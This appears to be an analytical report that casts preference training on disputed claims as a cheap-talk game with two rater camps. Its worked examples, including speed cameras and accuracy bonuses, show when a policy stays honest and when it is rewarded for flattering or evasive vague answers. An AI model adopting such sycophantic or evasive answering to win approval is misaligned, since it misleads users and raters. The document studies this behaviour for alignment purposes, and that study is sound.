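# Training language models on approval from divided raters, read as a sender game with several audiences

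## Preference training and sender games: the basic ideas

Developers usually finish training a language model with preference training, whose standard form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters compare or score answers to the same prompt, and the training then shifts the model towards the kind of answer they liked. Raters broadly agree about what a good answer looks like on many prompts, but often don't on disputed political and social questions. On those questions, the model learns from the approval of people with opposed views.

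Economists have studied a similar-looking problem for decades. A speaker knows something that the listeners do not, the listeners will act on what they hear, and the speaker's interests differ from theirs. Sender games are mathematical models of this situation. They show when the speaker will tell the truth, stay vague or say nothing useful, and some include several audiences at once. How far their results apply to a language model depends on the details of the game and of the model's training.

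### From raters' choices to a trained policy

Given a prompt $x$, a language model assigns each possible answer $y$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ and draws one answer according to these probabilities. The rule $\pi$ is called the policy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), which studies the tendency of models to endorse a user's belief even when it is false, describes the usual training procedure in these terms. The procedure begins with a base policy $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model before preference training.

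Developers sample answers from the model and show them to raters, most often in pairs, and the raters pick the one they prefer. Write $P_x(y \succ y')$ for the share of the rater population that prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ on prompt $x$. Nobody can ask raters about every answer the model might produce, so the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score $\hat r(x,y)$. The Bradley-Terry formula ties the scores to the choices:

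$$\hat P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y) - \hat r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Here $\hat P_x$ is the predicted share and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Two answers with equal scores should split the raters evenly, while an answer that leads by 1 should win about 73% of comparisons and one that leads by 2 about 88%. An answer that wins three comparisons in four gets a score about 1.1 above its rival's (own arithmetic). Adding the same constant to every score on a prompt doesn't change the predictions, because they depend only on the differences between scores.

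The formula has no term for a rater's reasons. One rater may prefer an answer because it is accurate and another because it flatters their beliefs, but both choices look the same in the data. Shapira and colleagues contrast this with training on verifiable tasks, where a unit test or a proof checker supplies the reward and a reward that favours wrong answers is a specification error. A reward model fitted to people's choices is supposed to reflect their preferences, so a systematic bias in those preferences also appears in the scores.

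The last step adjusts the policy so that it earns high scores without moving too far from where it began:

$$\max_{\pi(\cdot\mid x)} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \; - \; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy produces, with $r$ standing for the reward in use, normally the fitted $\hat r$. The second is a penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x))$ over answers drawn from the new policy. It is zero when the two policies coincide, and it grows as the new policy puts weight on answers that were improbable under the old one. The number $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes: a large $\beta$ makes the penalty small. (Many papers use the same letter for the weight on the penalty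 itself, which reverses its meaning.)

Suppose the base policy gives two answers equal probability and training would change the split to 90 to 10. The divergence from the base policy would be about 0.37, so the shift is worth making only if it raises the average reward by more than $0.37/\beta$ (own arithmetic). The problem has an exact solution, which reweights the base policy by reward. This solution matters once a trained policy replaces a speaker who reasons. Best-of-$N$ uses the reward model without this last training step. It draws $N$ answers from the base policy and returns the one with the highest score.

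### Games with an informed speaker

The simplest sender game has two players, a sender and a receiver. The sender knows a fact, called the state, that the receiver does not. The receiver starts with a prior, a probability for each possible state. The sender chooses a message, and the receiver hears it, revises the prior into a belief and takes an action. Both players' payoffs depend on the action and the state.

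An equilibrium is a combination of behaviour and beliefs in which nobody gains by acting differently. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4* of a graduate course at MIT, defines it by three conditions. In every state, the sender sends only messages that do at least as well as any other, given how the receiver reacts. After every message, the receiver takes an action that is best given the resulting belief. That belief follows from the sender's strategy by Bayes' rule, at least for messages the sender uses. The equilibrium is separating if the message reveals the state, and pooling if the sender says the same thing in every state.

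Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, illustrate the definition with a firm that must place a new employee, Sally, in a demanding or an undemanding job. She knows whether her ability is high or low, and the firm thinks both equally likely. If her ability is high, she gets 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one; if it is low, she gets 0 and 1. The firm also wants high-ability employees in the demanding job and low-ability employees in the undemanding one. Sally can tell the firm her ability. Lying would put her in the wrong job, so she has no reason to lie and the firm has no reason to doubt her.

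Now suppose the demanding job pays more, so that it is worth 2 to Sally whatever her ability. Both types would then claim high ability, so the claim would no longer carry information. The firm would rely on its prior and give everyone the undemanding job, because in this example it gains 3 from filling that job correctly and only 1 from filling the demanding one correctly. Even a high-ability Sally would lose, getting 0 instead of the 2 she would have received if the firm had believed her.

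Even the friendly version has an equilibrium in which the firm ignores whatever Sally says and she talks at random because it makes no difference. Economists call this babbling, and every cheap-talk game has such an equilibrium. Farrell and Rabin think it absurd when the parties share a language and have no motive to lie, since people start from the usual meaning of words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Equilibrium only requires the players' strategies to be consistent with each other, and several quite different sets of strategies can meet that requirement. To predict what the players will do, we need some further reason to pick one of them.

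Three kinds of sender game differ in what a message costs and in what binds the sender.

In costly signaling, sending a message uses up something of value, and more of it for some types of sender than for others. For example, an able worker may get an education that a less able worker would find too burdensome, which makes the education credible evidence of ability even if it teaches nothing.

Cheap talk has no such cost. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) defines it as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication", so a message can affect payoffs only by changing what receivers believe. Sally's remarks about her ability are cheap talk, and any credibility they have comes from the overlap between her interests and the firm's.

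In Bayesian persuasion, the sender commits to a rule for what to say before learning the state, and the receiver knows the rule and can rely on it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor facing a judge who convicts whenever guilt is at least as likely as innocence. In the example, 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor commits to an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones, which leads to convictions in 60% of cases, twice the rate under full disclosure.

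The prosecutor's 60% conviction rate depends entirely on the commitment. A prosecutor free to report anything would report guilt every time, and the judge, knowing this, would learn nothing and acquit. Wolitzky points out that cheap talk also differs from disclosure of hard evidence, because the sender has the same messages available in every state. Anyone can say "the claim is true", but only some people can produce the document that proves it.

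### Why a conflict of interest makes messages coarse

Cheap talk can reveal everything if sender and receiver want the same action in every state, but it achieves no more than babbling if their interests are exactly opposed. Most advice falls somewhere between. In the classic paper on these intermediate cases, *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) found that a biased sender reports only which of several ranges contains the state.

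In the textbook case, the state $\theta$ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. The receiver picks an action $a$ and loses $(a-\theta)^2$, so the receiver does best by matching the state. The sender loses $(a-\theta-b)^2$ and so prefers an action that is higher than the state by $b$, the bias. Both know $b$. If the receiver took every reported number at face value, the sender would add $b$ to the truth. A receiver who expected this would subtract $b$, and the sender would then add another $b$. Farrell and Rabin argue that this reasoning rules out only *precise* talk. Talk can still be informative if the receiver distinguishes only a few broad ranges, because the smallest available exaggeration may then be larger than the sender wants.

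How many ranges can survive follows from the sender who stands exactly on the border between two of them. Call the borders $\theta_0 = 0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_N = 1$. Told only the range, the receiver chooses its midpoint. A sender at the border $\theta_n$ must find the two neighbouring midpoints equally good, or senders just to one side of the border would switch messages. The sender's ideal action there, $\theta_n + b$, therefore lies halfway between them:

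$$\theta_n + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\theta_{n-1}+\theta_n}{2} + \frac{\theta_n+\theta_{n+1}}{2}\right), \quad\text{so}\quad \theta_{n+1}-\theta_n = (\theta_n - \theta_{n-1}) + 4b.$$

Each range is wider than the one below it by $4b$. This recursion is in Wolitzky's lecture, and the bound takes one more line. If the lowest range has width $w$, the $N$ widths sum to $Nw + 2bN(N-1)$. The sum has to equal 1 and $w$ has to be positive, so

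$$2N(N-1)b < 1.$$

The largest whole number $N$ that satisfies this is the maximum number of distinct messages in any equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, calculates that a bias of 0.05 allows three messages, a bias of 0.1 allows two, and a bias of 0.25 or more allows only one, which is babbling. The condition does not depend on vocabulary size, so a sender who can use all of English can still convey only two distinct messages when $b$ is 0.1.

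At that bias, the border between the two messages is at 0.3. The low message covers the states from 0 to 0.3 and leads to the action 0.15; the high message covers the rest and leads to 0.65. The receiver's average loss is about 0.031, against 0.083 with no information, and the sender's is about 0.041. If the receiver could rely on exact reports, the sender's loss would be only 0.01 (all own arithmetic from the payoffs above). The temptation to exaggerate therefore leaves the sender worse off, and in this quadratic case both sender and receiver prefer more informative equilibria.

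The original proof that equilibria of this form exist contained errors, but Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired it in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”*, and the theorem stands. More practically, the bound applies only when the state is continuous. When the state can take only a few values, the sender cannot exaggerate slightly, so a sender with a small bias may still be fully honest. Wolitzky's example has four possible states, spaced a quarter apart. With a bias of 3/16, a sender in the lowest state gains by claiming the next one up, because the resulting action misses the sender's ideal by only 1/16. With a bias below 1/8, the same lie would miss the ideal by more than the truth would (own arithmetic).

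### A disputed claim and two camps

The running example has a state with only two values. Someone asks a language model about a disputed factual claim, for instance that a town's speed cameras have reduced accidents. The claim is either true or false, and before hearing an answer everyone gives each possibility a probability of one half. Camp A wants the claim to be true and supplies 60% of the ratings, while camp B wants it to be false and supplies the other 40%. These numbers are stipulated to keep the arithmetic short. The Crawford and Sobel bound limits how many ranges of states a sender can credibly distinguish, so it does not apply directly to an example with two states. Their reasoning about temptation still applies, because a message conveys something only if the sender would not rather send it in the other state as well.

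The model could answer that the cameras reduced accidents, or that they did not. It could also answer vaguely that road safety depends on many factors and that cameras can be one part of a wider approach. Neither camp would object to that answer, but it leaves out whatever the model could have said about the claim. A vague answer differs from a clear statement of real uncertainty, such as "the two best studies disagree, and the evidence does not settle it". That statement makes a definite claim about the evidence, so it would be false if the studies agreed, whereas the vague answer would still be true.

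Farrell and Rabin describe a game in which the sender benefits from this sort of reticence. Sally knows which of two tasks is the efficient one. If she tells the firm, it hires her for that task and she gets a payoff of 2. If the firm doesn't know, it hires her as a manager who is free to choose the task, and she gets 3. A fully revealing equilibrium exists, but it requires the firm to interpret anything she says, even an open refusal to tell, as naming one task or the other. Farrell and Rabin find that implausible and expect her to keep quiet.

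A single vague answer may not show whether a model is honestly reporting evenly balanced evidence or pooling, which means giving the same vague answer in both states. In either case, a listener who starts at a probability of one half should stay at one half. Only the honest policy gives a different answer when the evidence is strong.

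## Matching the parts: model, raters, answer and reward

To apply a result about sender games to preference training, we first have to decide which part of the training corresponds to which part of the game. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) does this for a related theory, the study of how votes combine into a collective decision. It compares the two settings before borrowing any theorem, a procedure worth copying. In an election, every voter ranks all the candidates on a fixed list. In RLHF, the possible answers are endless, each rater compares only a few, and the training must produce scores even for answers that nobody has rated.

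They then ask which standard requirements on voting rules still make sense. Unanimity does, once they restate it for scores. If every rater prefers one answer to another by more than some margin, the preferred answer's score should also be higher by more than that margin. The requirement that a rule never end in a tie has no clear translation, because RLHF doesn't pick a single winner.

Restating a requirement can also change it. Condorcet consistency requires that an option win if a majority prefers it to each rival, but Dai and Fleisig's version compares the average strength of preference. With two camps of unequal size, the two versions can pick different winners. If 60% of raters prefer one answer by 1 point and 40% prefer the other by 2, the first answer has the majority, but the second is ahead by 0.2 points on average (own arithmetic).

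### The parts side by side

The table does the same for a sender game in which a model answers a question about a disputed claim.

| Part of the game | Nearest thing in preference training | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The policy; alternatively the training process or the developer | Partly. Knowledge, interests and the choice of words do not sit in one place |
| State | What the model internally represents as true about the claim | Uncertain. The representation may be weak or absent |
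| Message | The answer | Well, as long as the rater cannot check it. A checkable source in the answer is closer to hard evidence |
| Receiver | The rater, with the reward model as her stand-in | Partly. The reward model scores answers but forms no beliefs about the claim |
| Action | A score, or a choice between two answers | Poorly. It is a verdict on the message and decides nothing about the disputed matter |
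| Sender's payoff | The reward, less the penalty for leaving the base policy | Poorly. It depends directly on the words |
| Receiver's payoff | Whatever makes a rater approve | Open. At least three accounts are possible |
| Prior | What the rater thought about the claim beforehand | Partly. Camps may differ in what they believe as well as in what they want |

A sender in a game knows the state, wants something and chooses the message. In preference training, the policy contains whatever knowledge there is and produces the answer, but it is a rule and need not want anything. The training process has a definite objective but no information about speed cameras. The developer has interests and can reason about them, but doesn't write the answers and may not know whether the claim is true.

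Each choice of sender leads to a different theory. If the sender is the policy, the reward is its payoff, and we can ask which answer gets the highest reward on a given prompt. If it is the training process, we ask which policies training reaches. *The Algorithmic Advantage* (2026) does this for ordinary cheap talk. Its sender is a reinforcement learner facing a receiver that learns faster, and it proves a lower bound on welfare when their interests agree. If the sender is the developer, who could publish rules for how the model speaks, we ask whether the developer can commit to them. Users also disagree about where a chatbot's behavior comes from. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), some blame its flattery on a side effect of RLHF and others on a business decision to keep people engaged. For a disputed claim, the policy is the most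 useful choice of sender, since only the policy could give one answer when the claim is true and another when it is false.

It can do so only if something inside the model tracks the truth of the claim. There is some evidence of this on factual questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports work from the previous year that traced agreement with users to late layers of the network, where it overrides factual knowledge the model had learned. A sender who knows the state but reports something else might show the same pattern. But a model may have learned nothing reliable about one town's cameras. In that case a vague answer withholds nothing, and the sender game lacks the hidden state it requires.

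The truth of the claim about the cameras is fixed, so we can only see a policy answer differently in the two states by looking at many similar claims. A prior of one half then means, roughly, that half of those claims are true.

The rater is the receiver in this game, but she is absent for much of the training. The reward model takes her place, and *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls it a surrogate for human feedback. Even when she is present, she is an unusual receiver. Economic models usually give both sides their own interests, as *Predicting Decisions in Language Based Persuasion Games* (2020) points out. Research on learning from human feedback has mostly made simpler assumptions. In *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, Lindner and El-Assady (2022) criticise it for treating people as noisily rational and their feedback as unbiased.

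The receiver's action is a worse match. Sally's firm gives her a job and the judge convicts a defendant, and each has a stake in getting it right. A rater's score changes nothing about the cameras, and one rater has little influence even on the trained model. Dai and Fleisig cite a result on classifiers in which about 10% of the evaluators had to coordinate to change the learned model substantially. The closest match to a textbook receiver is a later user who reads the answer and then votes on whether the town should keep its cameras, but her vote isn't part of the reward.

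### Earlier games with a language model in them

Others have already described language models as players in communication games, though they hand out the roles differently. The closest to a sender-receiver account of RLHF is Nguyen (2023), in *Language Models are Bounded Pragmatic Speakers*. The speaker has an intention, for instance to give a faithful summary, and looks for words from which a listener would infer that intention. Since it cannot try every possible sentence, it combines a base speaker, which proposes likely sentences, with an internal model of the listener, which judges them. RLHF fits this form exactly if the base policy is the base speaker and the reward model supplies the listener. In the notation used earlier, training then aims at

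$$\pi(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\; L(y), \qquad L(y) \propto e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

where $L$ stands for the imagined listener.

The mathematics is sound, but it describes a cooperative game with one listener, in which the speaker wants to be understood and nobody has a reason to mislead or to doubt. Nguyen also points out that the reward model measures only how well an answer serves the intended purpose. It cannot measure what else a listener might conclude from the answer, which a theory of cheap talk needs to include. *CRAFT* (2026) extends the framework to several speakers, but not to listeners with opposed interests.

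The game in *An Evolutionary Perspective on AI Alignment* (Mattsson, 2025) has no listener. Two instances of a model each give an aligned or a misaligned answer, and the human judge appears only in the payoffs. If the answers differ, the aligned one earns $1-\varepsilon$ and the other $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ allows for mistakes. If both are the same kind, the instances share a payoff of 1, evenly when the judge has no favourite. Strategies that earn more than average become more common, so neither instance has to reason. With an impartial judge, both end up aligned. Mattsson concludes that a strongly biased judge leaves the less favoured instance misaligned and the other aligned. This follows from the payoffs if the strong bias appears only between two aligned answers. If it also appears between two misaligned ones, as the paper's stated condition requires, the favoured instance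 gains by becoming misaligned too, and no pair of pure strategies is stable (own arithmetic). The game contains no hidden fact and no message about one. Mattsson suggests that a signalling game would suit a different training method.

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) treats the model as the only player. The raters and the reward model are part of its environment, and together they generate the feedback. The model acts on an incorrect representation of that process, for example one that does not distinguish approval from accuracy, and its own behaviour can keep producing data that fit the mistake. This explains how flattery might persist, but because the raters are part of the environment, they have no interests for the model to cater to. Garrido-Merchán treats RLHF as a game with two players, a designer who chooses the reward model and a policy that responds to it. The raters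 only supply comparisons beforehand.

Other papers use cheap talk explicitly but apply it to different settings. *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the user as the sender, who knows the task and has to put it into a prompt, and the system as the receiver. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) does make the model the sender, in Crawford and Sobel's game. But the prompt gives the model the state, its bias and the payoff rule, so its interests come from the prompt, regardless of any that preference training may have left. The models rarely played the equilibrium and mostly announced the state plus the bias. As a result, at a bias of 0.12, their messages scored about 0.82 on a scale where 1 is full revelation, against 0.18 for the most informative equilibrium. A model that can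 state a payoff rule doesn't necessarily behave as a sender with those payoffs would.

Bayesian persuasion has been applied in a similar way. In *Efficient Model-agnostic Alignment via Bayesian Persuasion* (2024), a small model commits to a signalling strategy and announces it to a large model, which is the receiver. None of these works studies one sender addressing two groups of raters with conflicting interests.

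### When the words themselves earn the reward

The most serious mismatch is in the payoffs. In a cheap-talk game, nobody's payoff depends directly on the message. Garrido-Merchán describes the machine-learning equivalent as an extra output that "no reward term reads", so training can affect what the speaker says only through what the listener then does. Preference training instead uses a reward $r(x,y)$ that depends directly on the message $y$.

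That reward can reflect many things apart from accuracy. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* lists honesty, tone, format, length and taste among the qualities a reward model compresses into one number. A better-organised answer could get a higher reward without changing anyone's mind about the cameras.

Giving an answer isn't quite free, either, because the training objective heavily penalizes answers that the base policy seldom gave. Suppose that on some claim the base policy gave the true answer 80% of the time and the false one 20%. A policy that always gives the true answer incurs a penalty of $0.22/\beta$, and one that always gives the false answer incurs $1.61/\beta$ (own arithmetic). This is rather like a signaling game in which education is harder for the less able worker. The penalty is larger for falsehood when the base policy leans towards the truth, and larger for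 the truth when it leans towards a popular mistake.

Whether cheap talk is still a useful guide depends on why raters approve. There are at least three possibilities.

1. The rater updates her belief about the claim and approves if the result suits her. Someone in camp A likes an answer that leaves her more confident that the cameras worked.
2. She approves text that is close to her own view, whether or not it changes what she believes.
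3. She uses the answer to judge which side the speaker is on, and approves of speakers on hers.

Existing research touches on all of these without separating them. *When Your AIs Deceive You* describes evaluators who see only part of what an AI did and reward what they believe happened. Their approval depends on their beliefs, but they want a good result and have no side to defend. Approval of familiar views is closer to the usual account of sycophancy. Anthropic's *Towards understanding sycophancy in language models* (2023) suggests that RLHF may favour answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones, and Shapira and colleagues suggest that a reward model can learn the rule that agreement is good. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) offers a rough parallel for the speaker, using a model of polite speech with informational, social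 and presentational goals, but a rater's reasons need not mirror a speaker's goals.

The three readings give different predictions. Suppose the policy says "the cameras reduced accidents" whenever this is true, and with probability $q$ when it is false. A rater who knows this and starts at even odds will, by Bayes' rule, give the claim a probability of $1/(1+q)$ after hearing the sentence. That probability is 1 if the policy never says it falsely, two thirds if $q$ is one half, and one half if the policy says it whether or not it is true (own arithmetic). If raters in camp A approve of the belief they end up with, they should approve of the sentence less as $q$ rises. If they approve of the wording, $q$ makes no difference.

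Changing the speaker separates these kinds of approval further. The sentence could come from either the police department that runs the cameras or a motorists' club that has campaigned against them. The club's admission is more convincing, so a camp A rater who cares about the resulting belief should prefer it. A rater who cares whose side the speaker is on may prefer the police department, and one who scores only the wording should rate the two the same. Only belief-based approval keeps the central mechanism of cheap talk, in which words matter through what they lead people to think about the claim. If raters approve of wording, the sender only has to find popular text. Raters who approve of the speaker do draw inferences from the text, but about which side the speaker is on rather than about the claim.

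### Do the two camps hear the same answer?

A second mismatch is that individual training answers look more like private messages than public ones. A public message in a game reaches every receiver. In preference training, as Dai and Fleisig note, each rater sees a small fraction of the answers, and a small fraction of the raters see each answer. The person comparing two answers about speed cameras usually does so alone.

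The raters form a shared audience because one policy has to serve them all. A prompt like "Did the speed cameras reduce accidents?" doesn't indicate the rater's camp, so the policy must use the same probabilities over answers for everyone. In the running example, 60% of the raters come from camp A and 40% from camp B. Garrido-Merchán argues more generally that an agent trained against a population of partners adapts to the mixture rather than to any one partner.

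This changes when the prompt hints at the rater's camp. Suppose raters judge answers to prompts they wrote themselves, and some phrase, such as a complaint about speeding drivers, is three times as common in prompts from camp A as in prompts from camp B. When the phrase appears, the chance that the rater belongs to camp A rises from 60% to about 82%. A phrase three times as common in camp B lowers it to 33% (own arithmetic). Fairly weak clues like these can change which camp is in the majority, and the policy can then learn to address the camps separately. The amplification mechanism in Shapira and colleagues also depends on the prompt signalling the user's belief, because otherwise there is no belief to endorse.

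This depends on whether people rate replies to their own prompts. If a developer collects prompts from one group of people and assigns them to raters at random, the phrase reveals the writer's camp but not the rater's. The mixture stays at 60 to 40 however partisan the prompt sounds, unless raters try to judge as the writer would. When users give feedback in their own conversations, the phrase also reveals the rater's camp, because the writer and the rater are the same person.

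Even a neutral prompt doesn't fully reproduce the public setting of a game with two audiences, where each receiver knows that the other is listening and can consider this when deciding how far to trust the sender. A rater who works alone sees no other audience. She could trust an answer more because slanting it would lose the policy approval in the other camp, but only if she knew that the same policy also answers that camp.

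## What cheap talk before two audiences predicts

Preference training resembles cheap talk only if raters approve of the beliefs that answers leave them with. This section assumes for now that they do, but the condition can easily fail. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) gives the example of firms in the inflationary 1970s that could choose an accounting convention with higher reported profits. High reported profits impressed the stock market but also raised the tax bill. This was not cheap talk to both audiences, because the tax depended on the reported figure itself and not only on what the tax office believed.

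Where raters do respond to beliefs, the theory gives the exact conditions under which a sender can be honest with a divided audience. It also shows when a sender who could be honest would rather be vague.

### Honesty in private and in public

The model has two states, a sender who knows which one holds, and two receivers, A and B. Each receiver chooses between two actions, one right for her in state 1 and the other in state 2, and neither receiver is affected by the other's choice. The sender's payoff is the sum of two parts, one that depends on A's choice and one that depends on B's.

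Let $v_1$ be the sender's gain in state 1 when A takes the right action for that state instead of the wrong one, and let $v_2$ be the same gain in state 2. Let $w_1$ and $w_2$ be the corresponding gains from B's action. A negative value means the sender prefers that the receiver take the wrong action in that state.

In private talk with A, a separating equilibrium exists if neither $v_1$ nor $v_2$ is negative, since the sender then never gains by misleading her. The same goes for B and the two $w$'s. A public lie misleads both receivers at once, so in public only the sums matter:

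$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad\text{and}\quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

If the sender can be honest with each receiver in private, all four numbers are at least zero, so the sender can also be honest with both in public. The reverse doesn't hold, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative.

Farrell and Gibbons sort the possibilities into five cases. In full communication, the sender can be credible with each audience in private and with both in public, while in no communication the sender can't be credible in either setting. The other three cases arise only when there are two audiences. For example, a firm might be able to talk credibly to investors in private but always tell a potential competitor that the market is poor. In one-sided discipline, the firm cares more about investors, so their presence keeps its public statements honest and the competitor can learn from them. In subversion,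 the firm cares more about keeping the competitor out, so it can't say anything credible in public, even to investors. Subversion may also affect letters of recommendation, since the writer may be less frank when the candidate will read the letter.

In mutual discipline, the sender can't be honest with either receiver in private but can be honest with both in public. For example, a firm wants bond raters to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Neither would believe a profit figure the firm gave it privately. But if the firm reports one figure publicly to both, it can't overstate and understate its profits at the same time, so the figure may be credible.

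With two states, subversion can prevent honest communication with at most one receiver, because a sender who is honest with both receivers in private can also be honest in public. This need not hold with three states. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) finds three-state cases where some information reaches each receiver in private but none reaches either in public. Its example is someone explaining a plan to two sponsors who share its aim but hold opposite views on how to carry it out. A disputed claim may well have a third state, such as evidence that points neither way, in which case the two-state results somewhat overstate how much public talk can convey.

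### Adding a reward for accuracy

In the running example, state 1 is that the cameras reduced accidents and state 2 is that they did not. Camp A would like to treat the claim as true, and camp B would like to treat it as false. A camp is satisfied if its members end up treating the claim the way they would like to. The sender earns 0.6 if A is satisfied and 0.4 if B is, matching their shares of the ratings.

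With only these payoffs, the sender can't be honest, because when the claim is false, admitting it earns 0.4 and a believed lie earns 0.6. Camp B's presence cuts the gain from lying from 0.6 to 0.2, but the smaller camp can offset only part of what the sender gains by lying to the larger one.

Something in the reward has to depend on the truth. Let the sender also receive an accuracy bonus $t$, half of it for each camp that ends up treating the claim correctly. When the claim is true, the sender gains $0.6 + t/2$ if A gets it right. When it is false, getting A to see this earns $t/2$ but loses 0.6. The same reasoning for B gives all four numbers:

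$$v_1 = 0.6 + \tfrac{t}{2}, \quad v_2 = \tfrac{t}{2} - 0.6, \quad w_1 = \tfrac{t}{2} - 0.4, \quad w_2 = 0.4 + \tfrac{t}{2}.$$

The sums are $v_1 + w_1 = t + 0.2$ and $v_2 + w_2 = t - 0.2$. The first is always positive, so full honesty in public is possible exactly when $t$ is at least 0.2. Honesty in private requires a much larger bonus, 0.8 with camp B and 1.2 with camp A. The example therefore shows mutual discipline between 0.2 and 0.8. From 0.8 to 1.2 it shows one-sided discipline, because the sender could be honest with B alone but not with A alone. These results are this report's own arithmetic from Farrell and Gibbons's conditions.

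If camp A has a share $p$ of the ratings, the same steps give the condition $t \ge |2p - 1|$. A 90 to 10 split requires a bonus of at least 0.8. If everyone belongs to camp A, the bonus has to be at least 1, as large as all the approval at stake (own arithmetic). An opposing camp therefore reduces the bonus needed for honesty, and reduces it more the closer the camps are in size.

With two equal camps, a bonus of zero is just enough to meet the condition. Both answers then earn 0.5 whatever the truth is, so the sender has no reason to lie or to be honest. Wolitzky doubts that equilibria that rest on such indifference are robust. A small preference for one message, from any source, would determine what the sender says regardless of the state. A language model has many such preferences, for instance for phrasing the base policy favoured, so a balanced pool of raters with no reward for accuracy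 gives little reason to expect honesty.

One possible source of the bonus is raters who belong to neither camp and approve when they end up with the correct view. Suppose they make up a share $f$ of the pool and the rest still divide 60 to 40. When the claim is false, honesty earns $f + 0.4(1-f)$ and a believed lie earns $0.6(1-f)$, so honesty earns at least as much if $f$ is at least one sixth, or about 17%. If camp B left, $f$ would have to be at least three eighths, still measured as a share of the original pool. Between those two shares, honesty towards camp A depends on both the neutral raters and camp B being present (own arithmetic). McLean describes this arrangement in a version with three audiences and calls it two-sided discipline.

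Neutral raters are not always better than partisan ones at keeping a sender honest. If neutral raters replaced camp B, they would supply 40% of the ratings and camp A the other 60%. When the claim is false, telling the truth would still earn 0.4 and lying would still earn 0.6. The sender could be honest with the neutral raters alone, so this would now be a case of subversion (own arithmetic). When the truth is unwelcome to camp A, camp B rewards it as much as a neutral group of the same size would.

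All this assumes that the prompt doesn't reveal which camp the rater comes from. When people rate replies to their own prompts, the earlier phrase about speeding drivers enlarges camp A's majority and raises the bonus needed for honesty from 0.2 to about 0.64. A phrase equally typical of camp B makes B the majority and raises the required bonus to about 0.33 (own arithmetic). With a bonus fixed at 0.3, the model could be honest on neutral prompts but not on prompts containing either phrase.

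### When a vague answer satisfies both camps

A sender who could be honest in public may still prefer not to be. In an example from Farrell and Gibbons, a boss knows which of two employees will get a promotion and wants both to stay. Each must decide now whether to stay, and would rather leave if the other is getting the promotion. Telling them the truth would make one of them leave, but if the boss says nothing and each thinks she has about an even chance, both may stay.

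Each employee in this story, if told nothing, acts as if she will be the one promoted. Farrell and Gibbons call a game incoherent when uninformed receivers would act as if they were in opposite states. The receivers can still be rational, because they fear different mistakes. Each employee would regret leaving just before a promotion more than staying and not getting one. Incoherence doesn't guarantee that silence pleases the sender, because uninformed receivers might do the opposite of what the sender wants.

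In a coherent game, both receivers, when uninformed, act as if they knew the same state to be true, so vagueness has no such advantage. It leads them to do what one of the clear messages would have led them to do. A sender who can be believed can send that message, or the other one if its result is better for the sender, and so never does worse under honesty than under vagueness.

The kind of game the speed cameras produce depends on what each camp does without further information. Suppose members of camp A think that dismissing a true claim is three times as bad as accepting a false one, so they accept the claim if they think its probability of being true is above 1/4. Members of camp B have the opposite priorities and reject the claim if they put that probability below 3/4. Everyone starts at 1/2, and a vague answer doesn't change that. Camp A therefore keeps treating the claim as true,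 camp B keeps treating it as false, and both are satisfied.

In the second version, the camps are harder to please. Camp A accepts the claim only if its belief is above 3/4, and camp B rejects it only if its belief is below 1/4, so a vague answer gives neither camp what it wants. Both versions are incoherent in Farrell and Gibbons's sense, but the sender's reward for vagueness differs greatly between them. With an accuracy bonus of 0.4, the sender earns the following (own arithmetic).

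| What the sender does | Claim is true | Claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Tells the truth and is believed | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Asserts the opposite and is believed | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Answers vaguely, camps easily satisfied | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Answers vaguely, camps demand strong support | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Honesty is an equilibrium in both versions because telling the truth earns the sender more than a believed lie in either state. But when the camps are easily satisfied, a vague answer earns even more. The sender gets both approval rewards plus half the bonus $t$, since one camp is always right by accident, which adds up to $1 + t/2$. The truth earns $0.6 + t$ if the claim is true and $0.4 + t$ if it is false, so vagueness is better in both states as long as $t$ is below 0.8. For any bonus between 0.2 and 0.8, honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but the sender would earn more by being vague (own arithmetic).

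The honest equilibrium then survives only if listeners treat evasion as an admission, for example by hearing "road safety depends on many factors" and concluding that the cameras failed. If they take the sentence at face value and learn nothing about the cameras, the sender will switch to it. Sally's silence about her best task raised the same problem, and Farrell and Rabin expected her to keep quiet.

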